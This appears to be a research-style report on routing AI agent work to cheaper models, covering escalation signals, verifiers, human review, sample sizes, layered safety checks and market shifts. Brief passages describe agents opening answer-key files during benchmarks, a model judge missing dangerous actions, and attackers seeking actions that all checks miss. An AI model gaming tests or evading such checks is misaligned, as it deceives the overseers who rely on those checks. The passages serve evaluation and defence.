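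A suggested test before building a cascade is to run both models on a sample of tasks and measure the share that only the small model gets right. That share is the most accuracy that any escalation rule could add over using the large model for everything. If it is close to zero, a cascade may save money but won't noticeably improve accuracy.

They also recommend comparing how well each warning sign predicts errors with how well features of the request itself do. In their arithmetic test, a simple rule based on the number of digits and operations predicted the small model's errors as well as repeated sampling did. A team that finds such a rule can use it to route requests at no cost.

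### Failed checks and rules about the task

A failed check is more direct evidence of a mistake than confidence or disagreement. If the budget agent approves items that add up to more than the department's limit, something is wrong however sure the model was. One failure is seldom enough reason to escalate, because agents often recover on the next try, as Sapien's did on long tasks. A second or third failure on the same step is a better trigger. Checks also miss mistakes that nobody anticipated.

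Rules based on the task can cover some of those cases because they don't depend on the cheap model's attempt. *How I cut coding agent costs with model and harness routing*, by an intern at Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI agents, recommends escalating security-sensitive decisions and changes to high-risk systems, as well as repeated failures and conflicting evidence. A shop might escalate every refund above $500. This rule would escalate some easy cases, but it works equally well when the cheap model is confidently wrong. For most office work, it seems sensible to start with task rules and failed checks, and to add repeated sampling only if the cheap model is very cheap and its actions are easy to run on copies.

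Someone has to set the threshold for any sign that comes as a score. *Conformal Cascade* sets it using a sample of cases with known answers. The deployer chooses an error budget, say 5%, and the software turns each output into a set of plausible answers that should contain the right one 95% of the time. The system accepts an answer if it is the only one in the set and escalates the case if there are several. The same sample also provides an estimate of the cascade's cost at each error budget.

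Guarantees of this kind hold only if later cases resemble the sample. A deployer should also check whether the error budget is a share of all cases or only of those where the cheap model's answer is accepted. If half the answers are accepted, an error rate of 5% across all cases can mean 10% among the accepted ones. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) argues that an escalation rule alone does not test whether the errors accepted at each stage stay within that stage's budget.

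### Harvey and the frontier model as adviser

Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, lets the cheap model decide when to escalate. According to 凤凰网's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a Wall Street Journal report from 24 July 2026, Harvey gives everyday tasks to the open model GLM-5.2, along with a tool for judging whether a task is too hard. If it is, Claude Fable 5 takes over. Harvey's president said the company was trying several such arrangements to cut costs sharply without losing performance.

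Harvey and Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, had also tested a similar idea with older models. GLM 5.1 did the work and could call Claude Opus 4.7 for advice when it was uncertain. A task counted as passed only if the result met every criterion experts had written for it.

| System | Tasks passed out of 100 | Cost of all 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 alone | 12 | $121 |
| GLM 5.1 with Opus 4.7 as adviser | 18 | $368 |
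| Opus 4.7 alone | 14 | $954 |

GLM sent an average of 0.83 requests for advice per task. The four-task lead over Opus could easily be due to chance, but the 61% saving is too large for that. With advice, GLM gained six tasks over GLM alone, at about $41 in extra model use per task gained, which is little compared with the cost of a lawyer's time.

In a later Fireworks AI test, the worker consulted Opus 4.8 once after finishing each task and before handing in the result, so the review didn't depend on the worker noticing its own difficulty. Opus could read the work but not edit it, and was instructed to distrust the worker's account and inspect the actual changes. With this review, GLM-5.2's success rate rose from 59% to 66% on a set of software issues and from 76% to 80% on command-line tasks. On the command-line tasks, it did about as well as Opus working alone, at $3.50 per task instead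 of $6.61.

When GLM-5.2 reviewed its own work in the same way, it scored 58% and 72%, so a second look by the same model did not help. The samples were small (60 and 84 tasks), and the seven-point gain amounts to about four tasks. Fireworks AI also has an interest in showing that open models can do most of the work. Still, reviewing finished work usually costs much less than doing it, so a company may be able to have a frontier model review every task instead of relying on a warning sign to choose which ones to send. Also asking Opus for advice on the plan roughly doubled the number of consultations and did not improve results in five of six comparisons.

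The software engineer Addy Osmani notes that Anthropic's developer account has suggested the same pattern for its own models, with Fable 5 advising the cheaper Sonnet 5. At Arize, a daily search for serious bugs cost about $100 per run when Claude Opus 5 did all the work, and $15 to $20 when the open-weight Kimi K3 ran the search with Opus 5 as adviser. The team still accepted some of the resulting code changes, but it ran no matched trials to see whether the cheaper system found as many bugs. The account also warns that an adviser can judge only what it sees, so a poor summary from the worker can lead to poor advice.

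In legal work, the frontier model often fails too. In July data from Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on only 14.2% of legal tasks, at about $18.90 per task. It met 93.6% of the individual criteria, compared with 91.0% for GLM-5.2. If a hard task is passed from GLM-5.2 to Fable 5, a lawyer will therefore usually still have to finish it. Harvey has since tried to make a cheap model better at long legal tasks by training one called Tenet from the open-weight Kimi K3.

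### Filtering 4,000 build failures

Some companies don't need to ask a cheap model how difficult a case is. Mendral runs agents that investigate failures in software builds, which automatically assemble and test a program after each change. Luzzardi reports in *We Upgraded to a Frontier Model and Our Costs Went Down* that the system analysed about 4,000 failures in one week. Of these, 818 were new problems and 3,187 were recurrences of known ones, such as an unreliable test or a network fault.

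Claude Haiku, a small model, reads the logs of each failure and decides whether the team is already tracking the problem. It can search earlier error messages for exact matches or similar meanings. If it finds a match, the work stops. If not, or if there is any doubt, the case goes to the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6.

About four failures in five never reach Opus, and finding a match costs about 4% as much as a full investigation. If Haiku's check costs the same whether or not it finds a match, the cascade formula puts the total cost at 0.04 + 0.20, or 24% of the cost of investigating every failure. Opus also leaves most of the reading to Haiku by forming a hypothesis and sending Haiku narrow instructions, such as to return the exact error messages from one step. Haiku handles about 65% of the text the system reads but accounts for 36% of the spending on models. Mendral now pays less than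 when it ran everything on the mid-priced Sonnet 4.0.

The question suits a small model because Haiku can look for evidence of a match without solving the problem. Escalating when in doubt makes sense because an unnecessary escalation wastes a little money, while a false match hides a real fault. Luzzardi doesn't give the rate of false matches, the number a buyer would most want. If only 1% of the 3,187 matches were wrong, about 32 new problems went uninvestigated that week. The company has a separate process that periodically rechecks earlier conclusions, which should catch some of them.

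### Paying a person to check

If both models are likely to fail, or a mistake would be too serious, the case can go to a person. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that escalation then takes the reviewer's effort, and that the system's reliability depends on how good the review is.

A human reviewer is in effect an expensive verifier. Gemini costs $2.011 per website task, which would pay for about four minutes of a person's time at $30 an hour. If the cascade sent its escalated tasks to a person instead, and each took four minutes, a business with 200 tasks a day would need about 6.4 hours of that person's work and spend $33 on models each day.

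The shop could also keep Gemini and have a person review its answers to the escalated tasks. Suppose Gemini fails on 40% of them, each review takes two minutes, and the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong answers. Reviewing adds 48 cents to the average cost of a task, and correcting the rejected answers adds another 92 cents at twelve minutes per correction. This brings the average cost to $2.54 per task, and the share of undetected failures falls from 30% to about 15%.

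Most of the remaining failures are the 10.9 wrong answers per hundred tasks that the check did not flag. The reviewer never sees them, so improving the check or reviewing a random sample of unflagged answers would probably help more than reviewing escalated cases more carefully.

Human review can also cost much more than the model it supervises. Arize's engineers scanned their code for security problems using mostly cheap models, with a frontier model as adviser. The scan cost about $100, compared with an estimated $1,000 to $2,000 for Claude Fable 5, and found more than 20 possible serious flaws. A person had to confirm each one, which would cost more than $2,000 in total if each flaw took an hour at $100 an hour. Fable 5's findings would need confirming too, so the system with fewer false alarms could easily be cheaper overall.

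Reviewers may pay less attention when most of the answers they see are correct. In the website example, nine in ten of the answers that the check flags are wrong. If the cheap model were right 95% of the time, only three in ten of the answers flagged by the same check would be wrong. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in seven out of ten cases may start to skim, so a more accurate model can make its reviewer less reliable.

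An agent that asks for approval too often makes this worse. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who misses at least 10% of harmful actions, and more as requests pile up. They found that capping the number of requests per task reduced the harm a hijacked agent could do. Once the agent reaches the cap, the software automatically denies further requests. The miss rate is an assumption, so a deployer should measure its own reviewers' rate by mixing answers with known mistakes into the ordinary queue and counting how many the reviewers approve.

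## Testing the combined system and deciding

Each control changes the work that reaches the others. A stricter verifier sends more cases to the frontier model, and a new action limit can block a harmful mistake so that it leads only to a retry. A deployer therefore has to decide which results would justify the switch, then test the whole cheaper system against the whole frontier system on the same cases.

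### The test in order

The team starts by listing the kinds of failure that matter and setting the highest residual failure rate it will accept for each. For ordinary mistakes, the limit follows from the full-cost formula. If the cheap system saves *s* per task before losses, and an undetected failure costs *L* on average, the cheap system can afford at most

$$\Delta = \frac{s}{L}$$

more undetected failures per task than the frontier system. A saving of 40 cents and a loss of $20 allow two more failures per hundred tasks. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises tying the margin to a practical criterion of this kind and fixing it before seeing the data. A team that already knows the result can always find a margin to fit it.

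Next, the team draws cases from its recent work, leaving out any it used to adapt the harness. Each kind of case should appear about as often as it does in the real workload, since a test that covers only some kinds may favour the wrong system. There is no standard number of cases. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed finished benchmark results as if testing had stopped early, to see when a partial test would support the same choice between two agents as the full test. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, 15% of the tasks were enough, while SWE-bench Verified needed 90%.

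Even a complete test measures performance only on the cases it includes. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. A deployer needs to know the accuracy on the wider range, which is more uncertain.

Evaluators also have to check the answer key for errors. In τ-bench, a customer-service test, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors. According to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the original set and 71.8% on the tasks without errors. Evaluators also have to keep the agents from seeing the key. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes how agents taking another test could open a file containing the correct answers or find them in public copies of the test.

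The team then runs both systems on the same cases with the same checks. Each system uses the harness that works best for it, because a harness that helps one model can hurt another. The team repeats each case several times and counts severe failures separately, including attempts that a control blocked.

Finally, the team applies a decision rule that it wrote before the test. The usual choice is a noninferiority test. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) recommends this test when a candidate model has a practical advantage, such as lower cost, and only needs to be not much worse. The cheap system passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for its extra failures lies below the margin. Finding "no significant difference" is much weaker evidence that the cheap system is good enough. If the frontier system fails on 5 of 100 cases and the cheap one fails on 7 of another 100, the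 difference is not significant, but the interval still includes a failure rate almost nine percentage points higher for the cheap system. The rule should also allow an undecided result, as Huang's does, after which the team can add cases or keep its current system.

### Four sides of reliability

A test can measure reliability as well as whether each answer was right. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions. Consistency means behaving the same way each time, and robustness means coping when conditions change. Predictability means the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in their narrow sense, depends on how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm follows.

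The researchers measured these with twelve metrics on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents worked on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA test and the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and changed the names and formats of data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

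Reliability improved less than accuracy did. It rose moderately on the airline tasks and very little on GAIA, where agents have to navigate the web on their own. Most models handled broken tools well, but some did much worse when the researchers only reworded the request. The most common rule violation on the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The study compares models by size and type but does not report results by price. Google's range gives a rough idea, because Flash models are its lighter line. These are the airline results:

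| Model | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Within the 2.5 generation, the lighter model was as consistent as Gemini 2.5 Pro but less predictable and less robust. Gemini 3.5 Flash beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on every measure in the table and matched the newer Pro model overall. A model's generation seems to matter more than its place in the product range, though 26 tasks in one harness are thin evidence. A model that fails consistently also counts as consistent. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives that old, small model a consistency score of 0.74, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, despite an accuracy of 20.5%.

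The results suggest that a model's own confidence is a weak basis for deciding which cases to escalate. Given one task that an agent completed and one that it failed, the four Gemini models were more confident about the completed one only 52% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations should require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves the sandbox. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the accuracy needed for high-stakes autonomous work at 99.9% to 99.999% and advise deployers to build tests from their own data. Few organisations have enough data to demonstrate accuracy that high.

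### How many cases it takes

Suppose one system fails on 5% of cases and another on 7%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test with separate cases for each system needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.1126}{0.0004} \approx 2{,}200$$

cases per system. Telling 5% from 10% takes only about 430.

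Running both systems on the same cases usually reduces the number of cases needed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists McNemar's test for paired pass-or-fail results. The test uses only the cases where one system passes and the other fails, because the rest do not help to tell the systems apart. If both systems fail on 3% of cases, only the cheap one fails on another 4%, and only the frontier one fails on another 2%, about 1,200 shared cases are enough to detect the difference.

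Repeating cases is a poor substitute for adding new ones, because repeated runs of a case tend to give the same result. By the formula that reduced nine judges to about two votes, five runs of 400 cases provide only as much information as 667 independent cases if results from the same case have a correlation of 0.5. Treating them as 2,000 independent cases gives an interval that is too narrow, as Hong and colleagues found in simulations. Repetition does help show whether a score on a fixed set of tasks was due to luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that each agent needs about nine runs of the whole benchmark to detect a two-point improvement, and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

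Testing for rare failures requires far larger samples. If an agent fails severely with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no severe failure in *n* independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about $3/n$, so a test with no severe failures shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a severe failure. If one occurs, the test must be extended to about 47,000 runs in total, with no second severe failure.

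Published safety tests are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts. On StrongREJECT, a test with 313 prompts, the model would have a 73% chance of a perfect score. The largest of the eight test suites in the study has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect score there shows only that a model's rate of harmful answers is below about 1 in 700.

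An organisation with 2,000 labelled cases cannot show by testing that a ruinous mistake happens less than once in 10,000 tasks, because that would take about 30,000 cases. It has to make the mistake impossible, for instance by removing the tool that could cause it. If it can't, it should leave the action to a system with other evidence of its reliability, such as payment software with years of clean records. A frontier model would need testing on the same 30,000 cases, because making fewer ordinary mistakes does not show that it makes ruinous ones rarely enough.

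### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

Chemical plants also have to guard against accidents too rare to test for, and many use a method called layers-of-protection analysis. Engineers estimate how often something starts to go wrong and multiply that by the probability that each protective layer fails. Suppose a faulty level controller begins to overfill a tank once in ten years, the operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and the automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred. The tank should then overflow about once in 10,000 years. But the analysis counts a layer only if it works independently of the original fault and of the other layers, so an alarm connected to the same broken sensor as the controller does not count.

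The same condition applies to controls on an agent. If two controls each miss a share *p* of harmful actions, and their misses have a correlation of $\varphi$, the share that both miss is

$$p^2 + \varphi\,p(1-p)$$

If two controls each miss 10% of the actions they should catch, the pair misses 1% when their misses are independent, about 5% when the correlation between misses is 0.43, and 10% when they always miss the same actions. *SAGE* (2026) points out that without evidence of independence, the only guarantee is that the layers together miss no more than the best one alone.

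In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang (2026) tested checks on agents' proposed actions, separately and in combination, using 560 actions that a good check should block. The checks were a set of 174 text-matching rules and several model judges. Two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 (an older Opus answered some batches), each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, about half of each judge's misses, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and the Opus judge together missed only 1.3%. Judges from different companies also tended to miss the same actions.

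Ordinary programs can fail together too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently from one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

Rules and judges are not always independent. Yang detected no correlation between them, but a test designed to establish independence did not do so. On shell commands collected by another team, the rules and judges were about halfway between independence and complete overlap. The rules also missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in areas they were not written for, such as cloud security. Nobody was trying to evade them in these tests, but an attacker who knows the rules can look for actions that both the rules and the judges miss.

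A control's own accuracy is a poor measure of what it adds to the other controls. Adding a pack of cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by about a fifth, but the pack caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. A deployer should therefore choose controls that work in different ways, run them all on the same labelled cases, and count what they all miss.

### A refund agent from start to finish

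In an example with invented figures, an online shop receives 250,000 refund requests a year. Its current agent runs on a frontier model and costs 62 cents per request, including checks and staff time. The proposed agent runs on a cheap model, costs 6 cents per request including checks, and escalates doubtful cases to the current system. In a small pilot it escalates 15% of requests, which brings the average cost to about 15 cents. Engineering, labelling and test runs cost about $17,000, or 7 cents per request over a year. The shop would therefore save about 40 cents per request over that year.

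An undetected wrong decision costs the shop $20 on average, so the margin is two extra failures per hundred requests. Paying a stranger or revealing another customer's details would cost about $5,000. To keep the expected cost of these failures below 4 cents per request, the shop limits them to 1 in 125,000 requests. Showing by testing alone that the system meets this limit would take 375,000 runs without such a failure, which is as many requests as the shop receives in eighteen months.

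The shop therefore designs the system to prevent these failures. Its refund tool can refund only the card used to buy the item, and code lets the agent open only the logged-in customer's orders. The shop tests the system on 2,000 past requests, running each three times. In those 6,000 runs, the cheap model tries to open someone else's order 12 times, or once in 500 runs, and the code blocks every attempt. To stay within the limit, the code may let through at most one attempt in 250. Engineers can test that by sending 750 varied attempts directly to the code. Because a successful prompt injection could make the agent try every time, a second engineer also reviews the code line by line.

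For ordinary mistakes, the shop compares the first run of each request. The cheap model gets 260 of the 2,000 requests wrong. A check against the order records misses half of these errors, and a model judge misses 36%. If the two checks missed errors independently, about 47 would pass both, but 60 do. The checks flag the other 200 errors, along with 100 correct decisions. The frontier system takes over these 300 cases and leaves 16 undetected failures. The residual failure rate is therefore 76 in 2,000, or 3.8%, compared with 3.0% for the frontier system alone.

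Before the test, the shop wrote a rule that judges ordinary returns separately from disputes, which include claims that a parcel arrived empty. The cheap system takes over a group only if the whole interval for its extra failures in that group is below two percentage points.

| Requests | Cases | Only the cheap system fails | Only the frontier system fails | Both fail | Extra failures of the cheap system, in points (95% interval) |
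|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary returns | 1,700 | 12 | 16 | 24 | −0.2 (−0.8 to 0.4) |
| Disputes | 300 | 24 | 4 | 16 | 6.7 (3.3 to 10.0) |
| All | 2,000 | 36 | 20 | 40 | 0.8 (0.1 to 1.5) |

The cheap system handles ordinary returns about as well as the frontier system but handles disputes much worse. A shop that looked only at the bottom row would miss this and replace the frontier system for everything, because over all requests the cheap system is measurably worse but within the margin. The request form already includes the reason, so code can send disputes to the frontier system. With this arrangement the shop saves about $88,000 in the first year. Replacing the frontier system for disputes as well would have reduced the saving to about $60,000, because the extra wrong decisions on disputes cost more than the cheaper model saves.

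The shop then releases the cheap system in stages. For two weeks, the system decides live returns but its decisions aren't carried out, and staff read the cases where it disagrees with the frontier system. Next it handles 5% of ordinary returns for a month, about 885 requests, and a person checks every decision. The shop will stop the release if more than 28 decisions are wrong. At the failure rate measured in the test, that would happen by chance about 2% of the time. If the true rate were 4.4%, which is the frontier system's rate on these returns plus the full margin, the shop would stop the release about 95% of the time.

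If the month goes well, the cheap system handles half of the ordinary returns and then all of them, while the frontier system continues to handle disputes and escalations. Staff still check 100 randomly chosen decisions a week, and the shop keeps the old setup ready so it can switch back within a day.

### Warning signs and reasons to test again

The shop can watch for trouble with figures that its software already records.

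| Sign | What it may mean | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| More retries per accepted answer | Harder requests or a changed model | Check answers accepted after a retry, which are wrong more often |
| More escalations | The same, and a shrinking saving | Recalculate the cost; look for a kind of request that has grown |
| Fewer escalations, with no change in the requests | A verifier that accepts more wrong answers | Measure its false acceptance rate again |
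| Reviewers overrule more decisions | A higher residual failure rate | Apply the stopping rule from the release |
| Requests unlike any in the test | A new product, a new policy or a new kind of fraud | Send them to the frontier system until there are labelled cases |
| More blocked actions | A confused model or an attack | Read the blocked calls |

The shop expects about 430 escalations a week from about 4,100 ordinary returns. Chance alone would rarely push the count above 490, so a higher count is worth investigating even if nobody has complained.

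Some changes call for a new test before any sign of a problem appears. A new version of the model is one, and a change to the verifier's model matters just as much. Yang found that Claude Sonnet 5, used as a judge, missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 under somewhat different conditions. The older model also raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for the newer one. Switching from one to the other would change both the residual failure rate and the number of escalations.

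The model can also change without the deployer's knowledge. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, and an older Opus model answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was the response field that names the model. A deployer should record that field on every call and raise an alarm when it changes. Switching to a new hosting company is also a reason to test again, even if the model's name stays the same. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, scores the same model separately at each host on its *τ²-Bench* page.

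Changes to the instructions, tools, data formats, refund policy or escalation threshold can also affect the result. Repeating the full test after every edit would be expensive, so the shop can rerun just 300 of its labelled returns each time. That would almost certainly reveal a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 7%, but it would usually miss a rise to 3%. To detect changes that small, the shop has to rely on the weekly checks, which take about five months to cover as many cases as the original test.

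## Effects on access and market structure

When many organisations make the same choice as the refund shop, they affect what suppliers can charge and which users can afford a dependable agent.

### How far substitution had gone by late 2026

Flo Crivello, whose company Lindy makes AI assistants for email and calendars, says in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that the company's Anthropic bill had grown larger than its payroll for more than two dozen employees. In June he announced that Lindy had moved all its traffic to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4, at about a tenth of the cost. He says every AI founder he knows has switched or is thinking about it, though the founders he knows are not a random sample. Jon Gordner of Comment.io, which is building a document editor for programmers and agents, has stayed with frontier models because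 a cheaper one might leave his team with two or three weeks of mistakes to fix.

Larger companies seem more cautious. In June, executives told the Financial Times that they had capped usage, moved to older and cheaper models or adopted open ones, according to PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026). The bank UBS found that companies send different tasks to different models and use small ones for low-value requests, but that Chinese open models are not yet the first choice of most large firms, according to Longport's *UBS Corporate Survey*. UBS regards this as normal cost management, according to CoinEx.

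Usage records show a faster shift. Vercel, which runs a gateway that passes customers' requests to many models, found that the open-weight share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 36% in July. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the share on a similar gateway sold by Databricks rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. Databricks' sample covered more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026).

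Other sources give much lower figures. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts open models at 19% of companies' usage and 4% of their spending. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* finds from payment data that few customers of Ramp's expense software pay for a service that offers open models.

| Source | What it counts | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Tokens through its gateway, July | 36% |
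| Vercel | Spending through its gateway, July | nearly 9% |
| Databricks, reported by Blake | Tokens through its gateway, November | 30.9% |
| Menlo Ventures | Companies' usage, 2026 | 19% |
| Menlo Ventures | Companies' spending, 2026 | 4% |
| Ramp | AI-buying businesses that pay for a service offering open models | 6.4% |

These figures can all be right. Few firms use open models, but those that do are heavy users. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* puts their median AI spending in June at $248 per employee, compared with $10.59 for AI buyers in general. Open models are also cheap. If they process a share *x* of all tokens at *r* times the price of closed models, their share of spending is

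$$\frac{x\,r}{x\,r + (1-x)}$$

Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones $0.70, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Menlo study. That makes the price ratio *r* about 0.19, so a 19% share of tokens comes to about 4% of spending, as Menlo found. Vercel's figures, 36% of tokens and 9% of spending, imply nearly the same ratio.

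Gateway shares can also change quickly. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that the open-weight share on Vercel's gateway rose from 28.4% on 24 June to 62% on 22 August. A few large applications may account for much of the rise, since a single DeepSeek model handled nearly a fifth of July's tokens.

Companies that replace frontier models may most often switch to cheaper closed models rather than open ones. Ramp found that frontier models' share of tokens had dropped from a peak of 53% in August to 45%, and that cheaper American models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet were driving growth in volume. Some companies had made such models the default for all staff. Of the businesses that paid for services offering open models, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. These sources do not show how many companies spent any of the savings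 on controls.

Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that businesses' spending on tokens grew slowly at the frontier laboratories in October, by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. Cheap models are only one possible cause of the slow growth. The average price of a token fell 21% in a month, while businesses' total AI spending rose 1.65%. If both figures cover the same purchases, customers bought about 29% more tokens for almost the same money. Rivals were also gaining customers. The share of businesses paying SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October.

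### Who can afford the controls

Cheap models make it easier to start using AI. A company that wants to run an open model itself may need about $30,000 of equipment, according to an estimate in Fortune (2026), but it can avoid this expense by renting access from a host. The cost of controls is harder to avoid. Labelled cases, testing and control engineering cost roughly the same whether an agent handles many tasks or few. A set-up cost of $100,000 comes to $10 per task over 10,000 tasks, and to one cent per task over 10 million.

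Suppose a cheap model costs 5 cents per task and leaves undetected failures on 10% of tasks, or 3% with controls. A frontier model in a simple harness costs 50 cents and also leaves 3%. Each undetected failure costs the business $5, and the controls cost nothing to run once they exist. The full cost per task is then:

| System | 10,000 tasks | 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model without controls | $0.55 | $0.55 |
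| Cheap model with controls | $10.20 | $0.21 |
| Frontier model | $0.65 | $0.65 |

The large user builds the controls, while the small user runs the cheap model without them and has 1,000 undetected failures instead of 300. The small user's choice makes business sense because the controls prevent just 35 cents of losses per task, so they pay for themselves only above about 286,000 tasks. If each failure cost more than about $6.43, the small user would do better with the frontier model. Small users are therefore most likely to go without controls where each mistake costs them little.

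The same mistake may cost a customer much more. If every failure also costs a customer $10, the total cost per task is $1.55 with the uncontrolled cheap model and $0.95 with the frontier model. But the business still saves 10 cents per task by choosing the cheap model, and it may never hear about the customers' losses.

Actual budgets are just as unequal. In October, according to Kharazian, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the top 1% spent a median of $10,200. At those rates, $100,000 would cover about 25 years of AI spending for a median firm with 20 employees and about two weeks for a top-1% firm of the same size.

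Sharing the controls could help small users. In the example, the controls would save the small user $3,500 over its 10,000 tasks, so 29 similar firms could split the $100,000 and all come out ahead. Some of the software is already free. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues list NeMo Guardrails, Guardrails AI and Llama Guard, which variously filter text, enforce output formats and apply policies, among the tools most similar to their own harness. SpaceXAI has also released Grok Build, the harness behind its coding agent, as open source, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

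However, free software cannot supply a shop's refund policy or label its past cases. If that local work costs $10,000, controls do not save money over 10,000 tasks, even if everything else is free. The best option for small users is probably a finished agent for a standard job, from a supplier that can spread the cost of labelling and testing over hundreds of customers with similar rules. Each buyer would still need to test the agent on a sample of its own cases.

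### Where the money goes

Substitution has not yet moved most AI spending away from the frontier laboratories. Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, estimates that they took 69% of companies' AI spending in 2026, up from 50% a year earlier. The market grew more than fivefold, so everyone else's revenue still more than tripled.

The makers of open models have earned little from the models' popularity. DeepSeek had revenue of about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to a report cited in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). Its prices are low, and other companies can host its weights. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, was seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from hosting that model. Even at 30%, the three hosts would keep most of the revenue, though they would also pay for the computers.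 UBS thinks Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS have an advantage in controlling costs because they have their own chips and models.

Application firms with specialised data may gain more. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's open Qwen model for document-review work that it previously ran on Claude, and Harvey has done something similar for legal tasks. This is still rare, as only 10% of AI developers in the Menlo study train models further. Of those, 91% depend on outside partners, so specialist hosting and training companies also take a share of the gains.

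Selling a general-purpose harness looks like a weaker business, because companies often give away a product that increases demand for something else they sell. Nvidia publishes open models partly to sell chips, and SpaceXAI's free harness may bring customers to its models. A company that sells only a harness has to compete with free alternatives and with the model makers' own harnesses.

Model makers' own harnesses have gained a strong position in coding. Menlo Ventures estimates that spending on model makers' coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while spending on the rest of that market grew 2.9 times to $10 billion. By these estimates, the model makers' share rose from less than a quarter to about 70%. A bundled harness saves the customer engineering work, and its maker can train the model to work well in it.

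Pricing also favours the laboratories' own products. Gordner told NPR that monthly subscriptions from OpenAI and Anthropic offer tokens at a huge discount, which he doubts will last. If a $200 subscription includes usage that would cost $1,000 at token prices, an independent harness maker that pays token prices cannot match that with the same model. It has to offer something better or use a cheaper model, which may be one reason the coding company Cursor built on a Chinese open model. Bundling can therefore push independent firms towards cheaper models even as it keeps the laboratories' direct customers on frontier models.

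Kharazian finds in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* that the heaviest AI users buy from several suppliers, and concludes that there is no vendor lock-in. But a company can have accounts with three suppliers and still be unable to move a particular agent from one to another without new work. Suppose it has 50 agents with harnesses adapted to one model. Adapting each harness to a new model takes a $60 automated search and a day of an engineer's time to check the result, at an assumed cost of $1,000. Switching all 50 costs $53,000. If the new model saves $10,000 a month, the company needs more than five months to recover that cost, and by then another model may be even cheaper.

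Adapting a harness to one model makes it harder to switch to another, whether the model is open or closed. But a company with its own copy of an open model's weights can choose when to switch, while a company using a closed model may have to switch when the supplier changes the price or withdraws the model.

### How the open-weight lag affects prices

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. The estimate uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a person would need. For closed models this length has doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks about

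$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

times as long. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model can do tasks shorter than eight hours. That is too generous for a deployer, because success half the time is a very low standard for work without supervision.

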